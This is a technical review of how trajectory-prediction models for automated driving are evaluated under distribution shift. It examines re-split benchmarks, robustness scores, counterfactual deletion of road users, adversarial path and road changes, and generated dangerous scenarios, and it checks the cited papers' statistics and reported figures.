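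On Environments, the naive model's final error falls by 4.6%, so by this measure the held-out paths are slightly easier. The errors of the other four models still rise, by about 8% for Wayformer and MTR, 17% for SceneTransformer and 37% for AutoBot. Greater difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation for the increase than on the other two splits. Unfamiliar road layouts are a more likely one, since the four models that lose accuracy are the ones that use the map.

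### Fewer predicted collisions from less accurate models

The three larger models, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR, are far more accurate than the naive model on every split but have more predicted collisions. The table shows the EgoSafeShift results, with minFDE in metres and the collision rate as a share of scenes. The last two columns are robustness scores, where higher is better.

| Predictor | minFDE, seen | minFDE, unseen | Collision rate, seen | Collision rate, unseen | Quality | Stability |
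|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.96 | 11.29 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.76 | 3.35 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 2.29 | 0.79 |
| SceneTransformer | 3.83 | 4.14 | 0.064 | 0.078 | 1.98 | 1.02 |
| Wayformer | 2.11 | 2.36 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 3.26 | 1.03 |
| MTR | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.055 | 0.070 | 2.36 | 0.97 |

Navarro and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the larger models does not carry over to measures closer to safety. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but their way of counting collisions may favour the naive model. If their 0.25 m threshold applies to the distance between centre points, a predictor that keeps a car in its lane but makes it go too fast will register a collision, because the car passes through the centre of the one in front. A cruder prediction that drifts 1 m to the side would be missed, even though the cars would still collide in reality. Ettinger and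 colleagues, who used the outlines of the vehicles instead, had found the opposite order, with more collisions for constant velocity than for a neural network.

AutoBot has the lowest collision rate on all four splits, on both seen and unseen scenes. Two oddities in its other results make this hard to take at face value. First, its average error on the unseen scenes of EgoSafeShift is 3.58 m, larger than its final error of 3.35 m. The other models' average errors are between 35% and 40% of their final errors, as expected when errors grow with time. AutoBot's paths seem to end fairly close to the right place but stray from the recorded path before that. Such paths could miss other road users simply because they are not where traffic drives.

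Second, AutoBot's Brier-FDE exceeds its minFDE by 0.694 or 0.695 in every case, which is the penalty for a probability of 1/6. AutoBot therefore appears to give all six paths the same probability in every scene, so a planner can't use the probabilities to judge which path to expect. Either this version of AutoBot did not learn to rank its paths or something went wrong in scoring it. The result needs an independent check before anyone takes it as evidence that a small model is safer.

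### Quality and stability scores

To compare predictors across splits, Navarro and colleagues calculate two robustness scores. Both compare the error $m$ of a predictor $p$ with that of a reference $r$, on the seen and unseen parts of a split $b$:

$$\rho_{b,\text{seen}} = \frac{m^{(r)}_{b,\text{seen}}}{m^{(p)}_{b,\text{seen}}}, \qquad \rho_{b,\text{unseen}} = \frac{m^{(r)}_{b,\text{unseen}}}{m^{(p)}_{b,\text{unseen}}}.$$

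A ratio above 1 means that the predictor has a lower error than the reference. The score for the split is the geometric mean of the two ratios, averaged over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of five measures (Brier-FDE, minFDE, minADE, miss rate and collision rate):

$$R_b = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \sqrt{\rho_{b,\text{seen}} \cdot \rho_{b,\text{unseen}}}.$$

The overall score averages $R_b$ over the three shifted splits. The reference for quality is the naive model on the same split. The reference for stability is the same type of predictor trained and tested on the Uniform split, so the numerators are that predictor's errors on the Uniform split.

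Four of the five measures are based on distance, so a model can get a good quality score despite a poor collision rate. On EgoSafeShift, Wayformer has the highest quality score of all, 3.26, even though it has more collisions than the naive model. Its ratio is about 5.0 for minFDE but only 0.87 for collisions.

Stability has a different problem. Navarro and colleagues chose the geometric mean to penalise uneven performance, but it also lets a gain on seen scenes cancel a loss on unseen ones. Wayformer's minFDE on EgoSafeShift is an example. On the Uniform split, its error is 2.306 m on validation scenes and 2.327 m on test scenes. On EgoSafeShift, it is 2.113 m and 2.356 m, so the stability for this measure is

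$$\sqrt{\frac{2.306}{2.113} \cdot \frac{2.327}{2.356}} = \sqrt{1.091 \times 0.988} \approx 1.04 .$$

Wayformer's error is 11.5% higher on unseen scenes than on seen ones, even though a score above 1 suggests that it does better under the shift than without it. The score is above 1 because the seen scenes are easier once the riskiest are removed, and this gain outweighs the loss on the unseen scenes. Collisions likewise rise by 27% from seen to unseen scenes, yet the stability for this measure is 1.03. The unseen ratio alone, 0.988 for minFDE and about 0.92 for collisions, would at least show that performance got worse.

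Averaged over the three splits, Wayformer has the highest quality, 2.80, and the naive model the highest stability, 1.03. Navarro and colleagues note that the two rankings are nearly the reverse of each other and warn that a weak predictor may get only slightly worse on unseen scenes because it was already poor on seen ones. The naive model's first place in stability also depends on a single result, a score of 1.19 on Environments. Its final error there is 8.04 m on seen scenes and 7.68 m on unseen ones, compared with 10.56 m and 10.69 m on Uniform. Both splits divide the same collection of scenes, so an equally good model could not have a much lower error on both parts of one split. The Environments training run probably just produced a better naive model, which is possible because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split. Without that split, the naive model's average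 stability would be 0.95, lower than every other model's except AutoBot's.

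## What a higher error on held-out scenes does and does not show

A predictor's error can be higher on held-out scenes because the predictor never trained on similar scenes, or because the scenes are harder for any predictor. More recordings of such scenes should help in the first case. In the second, where drivers could plausibly do several different things, more recordings will help little and the planner has to allow for the uncertainty.

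The two effects can work against each other. Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, tested MotionCNN, a network that came third in Waymo's prediction challenge. It was trained only on the 7% of its trajectories that Waymo chose for the challenge, partly for their interesting behaviour. The other 93% are much easier. A constant-velocity model had an average error of 3.89 m on the chosen vehicles and 0.64 m on the rest, and because it is not trained, unfamiliar scenes cannot explain the difference. MotionCNN's error fell only from 1.48 m to 0.81 m, so it did worse than constant velocity on the easy vehicles, even though it made six guesses and constant velocity made only one.

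In SafeShift and EgoSafeShift, the held-out scenes are unfamiliar and probably also harder. Unfamiliarity and difficulty both raise the error, so the size of the increase is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

### The missing control

To separate them, researchers need a second predictor. Predictor A trains on ordinary scenes only. Predictor B has the same design and the same number of training scenes, but they include hard ones. Both then take the same test on hard scenes that neither has seen. With $E_A(H)$ for A's error on hard scenes, $E_A(O)$ for its error on ordinary ones, and the same notation for B, the rise in A's error splits into three parts:

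$$E_A(H) - E_A(O) = \underbrace{E_A(H) - E_B(H)}_{\text{unfamiliarity}} + \underbrace{E_B(H) - E_B(O)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{E_B(O) - E_A(O)}_{\text{B's loss on ordinary scenes}}$$

The last part should be small. It arises because B trained on fewer ordinary scenes than A did.

In SafeShift, MTR's predicted collision rate rises by 0.056, from 0.044 on ordinary scenes to 0.100 on risky ones. Suppose a second MTR, trained on both kinds of scene, had a rate of 0.048 on ordinary scenes and 0.095 on risky ones. Unfamiliarity would then explain only 0.005 of the rise, and difficulty 0.047. If the second MTR's rate on risky scenes were 0.060 instead, unfamiliarity would explain 0.040.

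Tests across datasets often include this control, because each dataset has a model that trained on it. The control changed the roundabout result of Lu and colleagues from a 10% increase to a 44% one. Neither SafeShift nor *ControlledShifts* reports it for its re-splits. Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences they report in *ControlledShifts* to the induced shift, on the grounds that they trained every model once per benchmark. That doesn't follow, because the held-out scenes also differ in difficulty, and a single training run adds differences of its own. Their stability score doesn't provide the control either, because it compares two models on different test scenes.

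The control would not need new training. The random split in *ControlledShifts* holds out 15% of the same 45,000 scenes for testing, so its test set already contains roughly 1,000 of the 6,750 riskiest scenes. Scoring both models on those scenes would be enough. In SafeShift, the overlap should be about 7,000 scenes.

### A rough check from the published figures

The published averages allow an indirect version of this comparison. Averaging A's errors on the risky and ordinary scenes, weighted by each group's share of the collection, gives A's error over the whole collection. The randomly split model's error is already an average over the same mixture. If missing the risky scenes in training did much harm, A's overall error should be clearly higher than that model's.

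For MTR in SafeShift, the blend is

$$0.8 \times 0.044 + 0.2 \times 0.100 = 0.055,$$

compared with 0.061 on the test scenes of the random split. A-VRNN's blend is 0.053, against 0.058. So the predictors that never trained on the riskiest scenes have slightly fewer predicted collisions overall than those that did.

That small advantage is probably not real, because the blend comes out too low even for the recorded paths. No model is involved in them, so their blend should match their rate on the random split, but it is 0.0074 rather than 0.008 to 0.009. Rounding explains part of the shortfall. The rest may come from the way Stoler and colleagues average their rates over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The riskiest fifth of the scenes has many more pedestrians and cyclists, so it should count for more than a fifth for those two classes. The recorded rates add up if the risky scenes have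 a weight of 25% to 33%. With these weights, MTR's blend is between 0.058 and 0.063, about the same as the rate for the model trained on the random split.

If unfamiliarity caused the whole rise from 0.044 to 0.100, an MTR trained on every kind of scene should score about 0.044 on all scenes, risky or not. The MTR trained on a random split averages about 0.062, so much of the rise must come from scenes in which MTR predicts more collisions regardless of its training data.

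The results for distance errors are less consistent. MTR's blended final error is 1.59 m both in SafeShift and under random splitting, but A-VRNN's is 5.32 m in SafeShift and 4.67 m under random splitting. The EgoSafeShift figures, with weights of 85% and 15%, also differ in direction.

| Predictor | minFDE, blended | minFDE, random split | Collision rate, blended | Collision rate, random split |
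|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11.01 | 10.56–10.69 | 0.050 | 0.046–0.048 |
| AutoBot | 2.85 | 2.50–2.52 | 0.024 | 0.016–0.017 |
| SceneTransformer | 3.88 | 4.28–4.33 | 0.066 | 0.067–0.069 |
| Wayformer | 2.15 | 2.31–2.33 | 0.054 | 0.060–0.061 |
| MTR | 3.24 | 3.32 | 0.057 | 0.054–0.056 |

Wayformer's blended error is about 7% lower than its error under random splitting, and SceneTransformer's is about 10% lower. AutoBot's is 13% higher, but this doesn't establish that missing the risky scenes affected AutoBot most. Its error on the *seen* scenes of EgoSafeShift, 2.76 m, is already higher than on the random mixture, so something made it worse everywhere. The cause could be the missing scenes or an unlucky training run.

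The check is too coarse to detect effects of this size. If unfamiliarity raised the error on the held-out 15% by 10%, the blended error would rise by less than 2%, far less than the differences in the table. The test scenes also differ between the two splits, and each figure comes from one training run. So the blends are evidence against unfamiliarity explaining most of SafeShift's rise in collisions, but they can't show whether it explains a tenth of the rise or a third.

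### Choosing scenes by what happened next

A further problem is that re-splitting by a score that uses the recorded future can separate scenes with the same history. For example, 1,000 scenes might share a history in which a car approaches a crossing that a cyclist is about to reach. In 900 of them the driver brakes early, and in 100 the driver brakes late and narrowly misses the cyclist. The re-split moves the 100 near misses to the test set.

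Suppose a predictor makes a single guess, early braking, which is 0.5 m off when the driver brakes early and 8 m off when the driver brakes late. After the re-split, its error is 0.5 m on validation scenes and 8 m on test scenes, even though no test scene differs from a training scene up to the moment of prediction. Under a random split, the same guess has an average error of 1.25 m on both sides of the split. Even the best possible single guess would have a high error on the near misses, because they are the cases in which the less likely outcome happened.

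The re-split also removes late braking after this history from the training data, so a predictor trained on it will probably use both of its two guesses on early braking. A predictor trained on the random split could cover both outcomes and correctly give late braking a probability of 0.1. Under the re-split, $P(y \mid x)$ for late braking is 0% in training and 100% in the test, compared with 10% in the traffic.

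Comparing SafeShift's scoring versions partly shows how much of its result comes from selecting scenes by their outcome. One version extrapolates every road user's path, so scenes with the same history get the same score, and what happened next cannot put them on opposite sides of the split. With this version, MTR's collision rate still rises by 111%, compared with 127% for the full score, so selection by outcome is not needed to produce most of the rise.

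This reply does not address difficulty, since the selected scenes may still give any predictor, even one trained on thousands of them, more chances to collide.

### Training on everything and reporting the hard cases

Researchers who mainly want to know how well a predictor handles hard scenes can train it on the full range of scenes, including hard ones, and report its error on the hard test scenes separately. This doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar scenes, but it is closer to how a developer would build a predictor, since no developer with recordings of near misses would deliberately leave them out of training.

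Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) take this approach with nuScenes in *SAIL*. They test SAIL, a predictor for rare and difficult paths, on two sets of hard cases. The first contains the 1% to 5% of samples on which Trajectron++, an older predictor, has the largest final error. The second contains the 1% to 5% with the highest collision risk, which they define as the largest inverse time to collision with any other road user over the whole path. The table compares SAIL's minFDE, in metres, with that of CSD on the first set and Q-EANet on the second.

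| Samples | Horizon | SAIL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by error | 2 s | 1.58 | 2.22 |
| Top 5% by error | 2 s | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| All | 2 s | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Top 1% by collision risk | 6 s | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| Top 5% by collision risk | 6 s | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Remaining 95% | 6 s | 0.79 | 0.86 |

SAIL's error on the riskiest 1% of samples is 1.9 times its error on the remaining 95%, even though Rao and colleagues did not keep risky samples out of training. Wayformer's final error rises by 11% under EgoSafeShift. The datasets and scores differ, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but difficulty alone can clearly raise error by much more than 11%.

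It is less certain that the second set is dangerous. Rao and colleagues define inverse time to collision as the closing speed divided by the distance, whether or not the two road users are on course to collide. Taken literally, this formula can rank ordinary oncoming traffic as far riskier than a real conflict. For example, two cars, each travelling at 15 m/s, pass in opposite directions in lanes whose centres are 3.5 m apart. When they are still 3.5 m apart along the road, the distance between them is 4.9 m and they are closing at 21 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 0.23 s. A car that is 20 m behind another, 5 m/s faster and on course to hit it has a time to collision of 4 s.

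Rao and colleagues also measured the overlap between the two sets, using the same ratio as *ControlledShifts*, and got 10.7% for the top 20% and 1.4% for the top 5%. Neither figure is higher than chance, since two random sets of those sizes would overlap by 11.1% and 2.6%. The paper concludes that the two kinds of hard case become more distinct towards the extremes, but random sets also overlap less as they shrink. By these definitions, a sample's difficulty for Trajectron++ was almost no help in predicting whether it was risky, so a good result on one set is no substitute for a result on the other.

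### Whose errors define a hard scene

A set of hard cases chosen by one model's errors is unfair to that model. Suppose two predictors each have an error of 5 m in 10% of scenes and 1 m in the rest, and their failures are independent. Both average 1.4 m. In the scenes where the first one fails, its error is 5 m by definition, while the second still averages 1.4 m. In these scenes alone, the second predictor's error is 72% lower, even though the two are equally good overall.

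This affects the first half of the SAIL table. The samples there were selected by Trajectron++'s error, and several of the predictors that Rao and colleagues compare on them are variants of Trajectron++, which probably fail in many of the same places. On the top 1% by error, the plainest variant has a final error of 4.43 m, nearly three times SAIL's 1.58 m. SAIL's training also helped it, because it learned to estimate the quantities that define the hard sets, including Trajectron++'s error. Without that part of the training, its error on the same 1% is 2.10 m.

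To reduce the bias, Rao and colleagues add a test that scores each predictor on its own worst samples. Over six seconds, with the best of five guesses, the average final error on the worst 1% of samples is 17.2 m for SAIL, 18.8 m for Q-EANet and 21.7 m for MTR. SAIL leads the next-best predictor by 8%. On the samples selected using Trajectron++, it led by 29%, with a different predictor in second place. The new test is a fair way to compare how bad the worst failures get, but it cannot show which predictor would do better in the same situation, because each is scored on different samples.

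Another remedy is to select the scenes using the results of all the models under comparison. *CoIRL-AD* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an end-to-end planner, a network that goes from camera images to the ego vehicle's own path without separate predictions of other road users. It applies the same criteria to this planner and to LAW, the planner it builds on, then tests both on every scene that was hard for either. (The main text describes an older method, which selects scenes using only LAW's results, but the appendix gives the symmetric one.) In the example of two equally good predictors, this combined set contains 19% of all scenes and both have an average error of 3.1 m on it, so neither has an advantage. The drawback is that the set changes whenever someone adds another model.

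One set contains the 2,247 scenes in which at least one planner was more than 0.3 m off after one second, 0.6 m after two and 1 m after three. On these scenes, CoIRL-AD has a lower average distance error than LAW (0.97 m versus 1.04 m) and a lower average collision rate (0.25% versus 0.34%).

The other set contains the 124 scenes in which at least one planner had a collision within three seconds. The three-second collision rate falls from 18.8% to 15.2% on this set, a reduction of 19%, and from 0.46% to 0.37% on the whole of nuScenes, a reduction of 20%. The two reductions have to agree because neither planner collides in the scenes outside the set. Leaving those scenes out multiplies both planners' rates by about 40, which does not change their ratio. The result therefore adds almost nothing to the figures for the full dataset, although Zheng and colleagues take it as evidence of a substantial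 improvement in rare and challenging scenes.

### From hard scenes to an overall rate

A rate on hard scenes becomes an overall rate only in combination with rates for all the other kinds of scene, each weighted by how often that kind occurs:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

where $r_k$ is the error or collision rate on scenes of kind $k$ and $w_k$ is their share of the traffic.

The weights can reverse a ranking of models. Besides MotionCNN, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested a recurrent network that receives only the road user's own past. Its average error for vehicles was 2.03 m on the 7% that Waymo chose, compared with 1.48 m for MotionCNN. On the other 93%, it was 0.39 m, compared with 0.81 m for MotionCNN. Weighted by these shares, the recurrent network averages 0.51 m and MotionCNN 0.85 m, barely better than constant velocity at 0.87 m. MotionCNN would have the lower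 average only if the difficult vehicles made up more than 43% of the total. The comparison is little evidence about the two designs, since the recurrent network had trained on all trajectories, but it does show that choosing a model by its error on the hard set alone can mean choosing the one with the much higher overall error.

The weights for real traffic are mostly unknown. The 7% is a share of a dataset that Waymo had already searched for interesting scenes, and includes pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. The 20% in SafeShift is simply the threshold that Stoler and colleagues chose. If scenes that risky made up 1% of ordinary driving, MTR's overall collision rate would be

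$$0.99 \times 0.044 + 0.01 \times 0.100 = 0.045 .$$

Another model with a rate of 0.080 on the risky scenes and 0.060 on the rest would do better than MTR on the hard set, but its overall rate would be 0.060. To estimate the share of each kind of scene, researchers would need recordings that nobody had selected for interesting scenes, and enough of them to count the rare kinds. Simulations that make dangerous events more frequent than they are on the road need the same kind of correction before researchers can use them to estimate a rate.

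The severity of collisions also matters, not just their frequency. A predicted path that clips a parked car at walking speed and one that runs through a pedestrian at 50 km/h each count as one collision in $r_k$. A developer might reasonably accept a higher overall rate in exchange for fewer collisions of the second kind. Accounting for this requires a second weight, for severity, which none of these studies estimates.

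The formula can also be used to check published tables. In the risk-based part of the SAIL results, the figures for the top 5% and the remaining 95% imply an overall error of $0.05 \times 1.40 + 0.95 \times 0.79 = 0.82$ m, but Rao and colleagues report 0.88 m for all samples. The gap is larger for Q-EANet, at 0.89 m against 0.99 m. The error-based figures are consistent. Unless the remaining 95% is defined differently, at least one number in each risk-based row is wrong, which is another reason not to rely heavily on that comparison.

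### How much of a difference can be chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind of scene would give a slightly different rate. For a share $p$ of $n$ independent scenes, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{6750}} \approx 0.003$$

at a collision rate of 0.06 and the 6,750 test scenes of *ControlledShifts*. The validation set is the same size, so the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.004. Differences of less than twice that, or 0.008, could easily be chance.

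On EgoSafeShift, the rates of SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR rise by 0.014 or 0.015, which is between three and four standard errors. AutoBot's rate rises by only 0.010, but its rates and standard error are lower, so the rise is still more than three standard errors. Sampling of scenes is unlikely to explain any of these four rises. The naive model's rise of 0.004 is about one standard error and could well be due to sampling.

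The fall in collisions on Environments does not pass the same test. The largest change is SceneTransformer's, from 0.073 to 0.066, which is 1.6 standard errors. The fall across all five models is weak further evidence, because they share the same scenes and Wayformer's fall is only 0.09%. The simplest reading is that holding out unusual road layouts raised the distance error and had no measurable effect on predicted collisions.

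The standard error of 0.003 is probably too small. It assumes that the scenes are independent, but researchers often cut several overlapping windows from one Waymo recording. If every scene in the test set had a near-copy, the standard error would be 0.004. The 0.003 also leaves out the variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by training the model more than once, however many test scenes they use.

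Detecting small differences requires far larger test sets than these. To distinguish a rate of 0.060 from one of 0.063 at two standard errors, each set would need about 50,000 independent scenes, more than the whole collection in *ControlledShifts*. Collisions on an ego vehicle's planned path are even rarer. The 20% reduction that Zheng and colleagues report over three seconds is equivalent to about 23 colliding scenes for LAW and 19 for CoIRL-AD, so different outcomes in four or five scenes would have erased the improvement.

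## Altered and generated traffic

Re-splits are limited to recorded traffic, which contains few crashes. Researchers can also alter the recorded scenes by deleting road users, shifting observed paths, bending the road or making a driver behave dangerously. They can then score the same trained predictor on a scene before and after the change, a control that re-splits lack, but they have no record of what people would have done in the altered scene.

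### Deleting road users who don't matter

*CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid this problem by deleting only road users who had no influence on the ego vehicle, so that its recorded path is still the right answer. Five people watched each 20-second recording from Waymo's validation data and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would change how a human drove the ego vehicle. They were told to include doubtful cases, and a single vote was enough to count a road user as causal. In a queue of cars, however, they only had to mark the one directly ahead.

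On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were marked as causal. Of these, 24% were marked by only one of the five people, so the boundary between causal and non-causal road users is unclear even with generous instructions.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all non-causal road users and used several predictors to forecast the ego vehicle's path, the only path the labels cover. The table gives minADE over six predictions, in metres, for the versions of the predictors trained only on ego vehicles.

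| Predictor | Before deletion | After deletion | Rise in the average | Average change per scene, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 5.1% | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 6.0% | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 3.3% | 25.7% |

The paper's main result, a change of 25% to 38%, comes from the last column. It measures how far the error moves in either direction:

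$$\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{after}} - \mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{before}} \right| .$$

If the error rises from 0.40 m to 0.50 m in one scene and falls from 0.40 m to 0.32 m in another, the average size of the change is 0.09 m, or 22%, but the average error rises by only 0.01 m. Deleting the irrelevant road users reduced the error in 43% of the scenes. The predictions are therefore unstable, but not much worse on average.

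Much of the effect comes from how many road users are deleted. Averaged over six versions of the predictors, the error changed by 0.131 m when Roelofs and colleagues deleted every non-causal road user and by 0.145 m when they deleted every causal one. When they deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the error changed by 0.051 m, so the predictors are more sensitive to causal road users when the number deleted is the same.

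On its own, deleting road users raised the final distance error by 0.5% to 8.5%, far less than the 21% to 27% increase on the BackgroundAgents benchmark, which uses the same labels. The BackgroundAgents test scenes had more road users deleted, but much of the increase in error there probably came from the scenes being harder.

Deletion had little effect on predicted collisions. The share of predictions that overlapped another road user was between 0.167 and 0.211 before deletion and changed by between −0.001 and +0.011.

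A more basic difficulty is that a road user can be informative without being causal. Suppose cars in the next lane slow down for debris that is missing from the predictor's input. The ego vehicle's driver also slows down for the debris, and would have done so without those cars. A good predictor should still use the cars as evidence and change its forecast when they are removed from the input. Some of the forecast changes in *CausalAgents* may therefore be reasonable.

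Others are clearly mistakes. In one scene, MultiPath++ began predicting right turns in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that predictors partly infer the road's shape from the traffic, even though they receive a map.

Roelofs and colleagues made the predictions more stable by varying the training data, randomly dropping stationary road users. For a MultiPath++ trained on all road users, the average change fell from 0.226 m to 0.183 m, and the error on unaltered scenes fell from 0.900 m to 0.819 m.

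### Worst-case changes to motion and roads

Earlier work looked for the small change that most worsens a prediction. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who drives near an autonomous vehicle to mislead its predictor. For example, the attacker drives straight on, but tiny movements make the predictor expect a lane change, and the autonomous vehicle brakes unnecessarily on a motorway.

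To find such movements, they started with a random change to the observed path. They then calculated which adjustment would increase the prediction error most, took a small step in that direction, and repeated these two operations up to 100 times. At each step they scaled the change down until speed, acceleration and jerk were within three standard deviations of their dataset averages and no position moved by more than 1 m. A car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane can move 1 m sideways before it touches the lane marking.

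In tests on ten combinations of predictor and dataset, these changes raised the prediction error by about 150%. In 62.2% of the attacks, the prediction shifted by more than half a lane width. Smoothing the paths and adding random changes to the training data reduced the error under attack by 28%.

*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter limit, generating the altered paths with a model of vehicle dynamics so that a real car could drive them. The usual error measures still rose by more than 50%, and errors weighted by their importance for planning rose by more than 37%. A follow-up, *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), trained predictors on such attacks, which improved performance by 46% on altered data but worsened it by 3% on ordinary data.

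Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, found that in more than 60% of existing scenes, they could alter the road so that a predictor forecast the car driving off it. Training on altered scenes reduced the off-road rate by 30% to 40%. *Stay on Track* (2023) describes the alteration as adding a curve to the road ahead while leaving the car's past motion and the road behind it unchanged. It attributes failures like these to predictors relying too much on past motion, which is a poor guide just before a car turns.

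A driver who can see a sharp bend usually slows down before reaching it. A car that enters a bend with a radius of 30 m at 15 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of $15^2/30 = 7.5$ m/s², close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. If the past motion shows no braking, the predictor receives a history that hardly any driver would produce on that road. Bahari and colleagues apply physical constraints for this reason, and argue that their scenes are realistic because such roads exist. That is better evidence that the road shapes are realistic than that drivers would approach them this way.

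The weakness persists in later predictors. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) repeated the bent-road test, and Wayformer's off-road score (lower is better) rose from 2.73 to 8.89 on nuScenes and from 0.68 to 4.16 on Argoverse 2. Training with a penalty for leaving the road lowered the scores on altered roads to 7.41 and 1.69. It also lowered the scores on ordinary roads, to 1.58 and 0.28, so the altered roads still raised the Argoverse 2 score about sixfold. Like SafeShift's collision loss, the penalty improved results on both ordinary and altered roads but did not make the predictor less sensitive to the shift.

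### Dangerous drivers modelled on real crashes

Other methods create a dangerous situation by giving one road user a new path. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe that existing methods of this kind tend to produce overly aggressive drivers, and they use real crashes to choose more believable ones.

To recognise unsafe behaviour, they first use SafeShift's scores to compare what each road user in the Waymo data did with what would have happened if it had continued along its lane at constant speed. They label the behaviour safe if the recorded path scores clearly lower and unsafe if it scores clearly higher. They then train a network based on MTR to represent each behaviour as a list of numbers, so that behaviours from the same class are close together.

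To include real crashes, they refined this representation with surveillance videos. They kept about 144 crash scenarios from roughly 1,000 videos, extracted approximate paths for 385 road users with automatic vision tools, and labelled by hand who had braked, swerved or failed to react.

Scene generation starts with a predictor called DenseTNT, which proposes 32 possible paths for one road user. RCG keeps the six that come closest to the paths the ego vehicle took in up to five earlier runs, then picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour, measured by the average distance to its nearest neighbours in the representation. Stoler and colleagues added this selection step to two existing generators: CAT, in which the dangerous driver follows a fixed path, and SEAL, in which the driver can react.

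They measure danger by how often driving policies complete the scene successfully. They measure realism by comparing the distributions of heading and acceleration with those of the recorded drivers, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to be moved to match the other. Heading barely differs between the generators, so the table shows only acceleration.

| Scenes | Success rate | Distance from recorded acceleration |
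|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 55.5% | 0.032 |
| Hard recorded scenes | 37.1% | 0.050 |
| CAT | 32.1% | 0.291 |
| CAT with RCG | 39.2% | 0.281 |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 0.160 |
| SEAL with RCG | 39.1% | 0.117 |

RCG makes the scenes less dangerous and somewhat more realistic, though the gain in realism is clear only with SEAL. Even with SEAL, the distance in acceleration is more than three times that of ordinary recorded scenes.

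RCG tests a whole driving policy rather than a predictor. Stoler and colleagues trained policies in a simulator on 400 scenes altered by each generator, then tested them in seven settings. They report that RCG improved success rates by a relative 9.2%. Averaged over all settings, success rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL.

This gain comes mainly from the policies leaving the road less often. The crash rate barely changed, going from 28.5% to 28.6% with CAT and from 31.3% to 30.7% with SEAL. On hard, unaltered recorded scenes, the policy trained with SEAL succeeded 36.5% of the time with or without RCG.

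The crash videos seem to help. Without them, the version built on SEAL reached 38.4%, slightly below SEAL alone, and with them it reached 42.8%.

### Removing a yielding driver's safety margin

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start from a safe recording and look for the road user whose behaviour kept it safe. Often this is a driver who waited for the ego vehicle to pass. They find the point where each road user's path comes closest to the ego vehicle's, and calculate a conflict score. When the paths cross, it is

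$$s = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t + 0.5},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed in m/s and $\Delta t$ is the difference between the arrival times in seconds. A car that crosses 2 s after the ego vehicle at a relative speed of 10 m/s scores 4. If it crosses after only 0.5 s, it scores 10. Crossing conflicts take priority over those between vehicles following each other, and within each kind the highest score wins.

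A diffusion model then generates new paths for everyone in the scene. Such a model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into plausible motion. During this process, CounterScene pulls the chosen road user towards the conflict point and reduces the gap between the arrival times:

$$\Delta t' = \Delta t\,(1-p), \qquad p \geq 0.5,$$

where $p$ measures progress from 0 to 1. A gap of 2 s shrinks to 0.5 s at $p = 0.75$ and to nothing at $p = 1$. The other road users respond as the model has learned from recorded traffic, and a penalty on jerk discourages abrupt movements.

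Jing and colleagues tested this on 100 nuScenes scenes. They measured danger by the share of scenes in which the ego vehicle collides, and realism by the average distance from the recorded paths and how often road users leave the road. The results below are averaged over horizons of eight to ten seconds.

| Method | Collision rate | Distance from recording | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 m | 0.8% |
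| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 m | 2.3% |
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 m | 1.9% |

CounterScene compares its collision rate with the 12.3% of CCDiff, which it calls the strongest baseline, but STRIVE's rate was higher than CCDiff's. CounterScene still leads on both collisions and distance.

The 22.7% collision rate also reflects selection, because Jing and colleagues generated 16 versions of each scene for every method and kept the most dangerous one. The rate therefore measures how well the method finds collisions, not how likely they are. If every version had the same independent chance $q$ of a collision, then $1-(1-q)^{16} = 0.227$ gives $q \approx 1.6\%$.

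Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. CCDiff's collision rate falls from 18% at seven seconds to 9% at eight, although a longer run should include every earlier collision. The full version of CounterScene has a ten-second collision rate of 26% in one table and 32% in another. The paper also reports a hard-braking rate, but its printed formula multiplies the size of the acceleration by the cosine of the vehicle's heading, so a car with a heading of zero could never count as braking.

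Distance from the recording is a limited measure of realism as well. A small distance means the alteration was small, but a real driver might not behave that way. The distance is also averaged over all road users, so if one of twenty strays 10 m from its recorded path and the rest follow theirs exactly, the average is 0.5 m.

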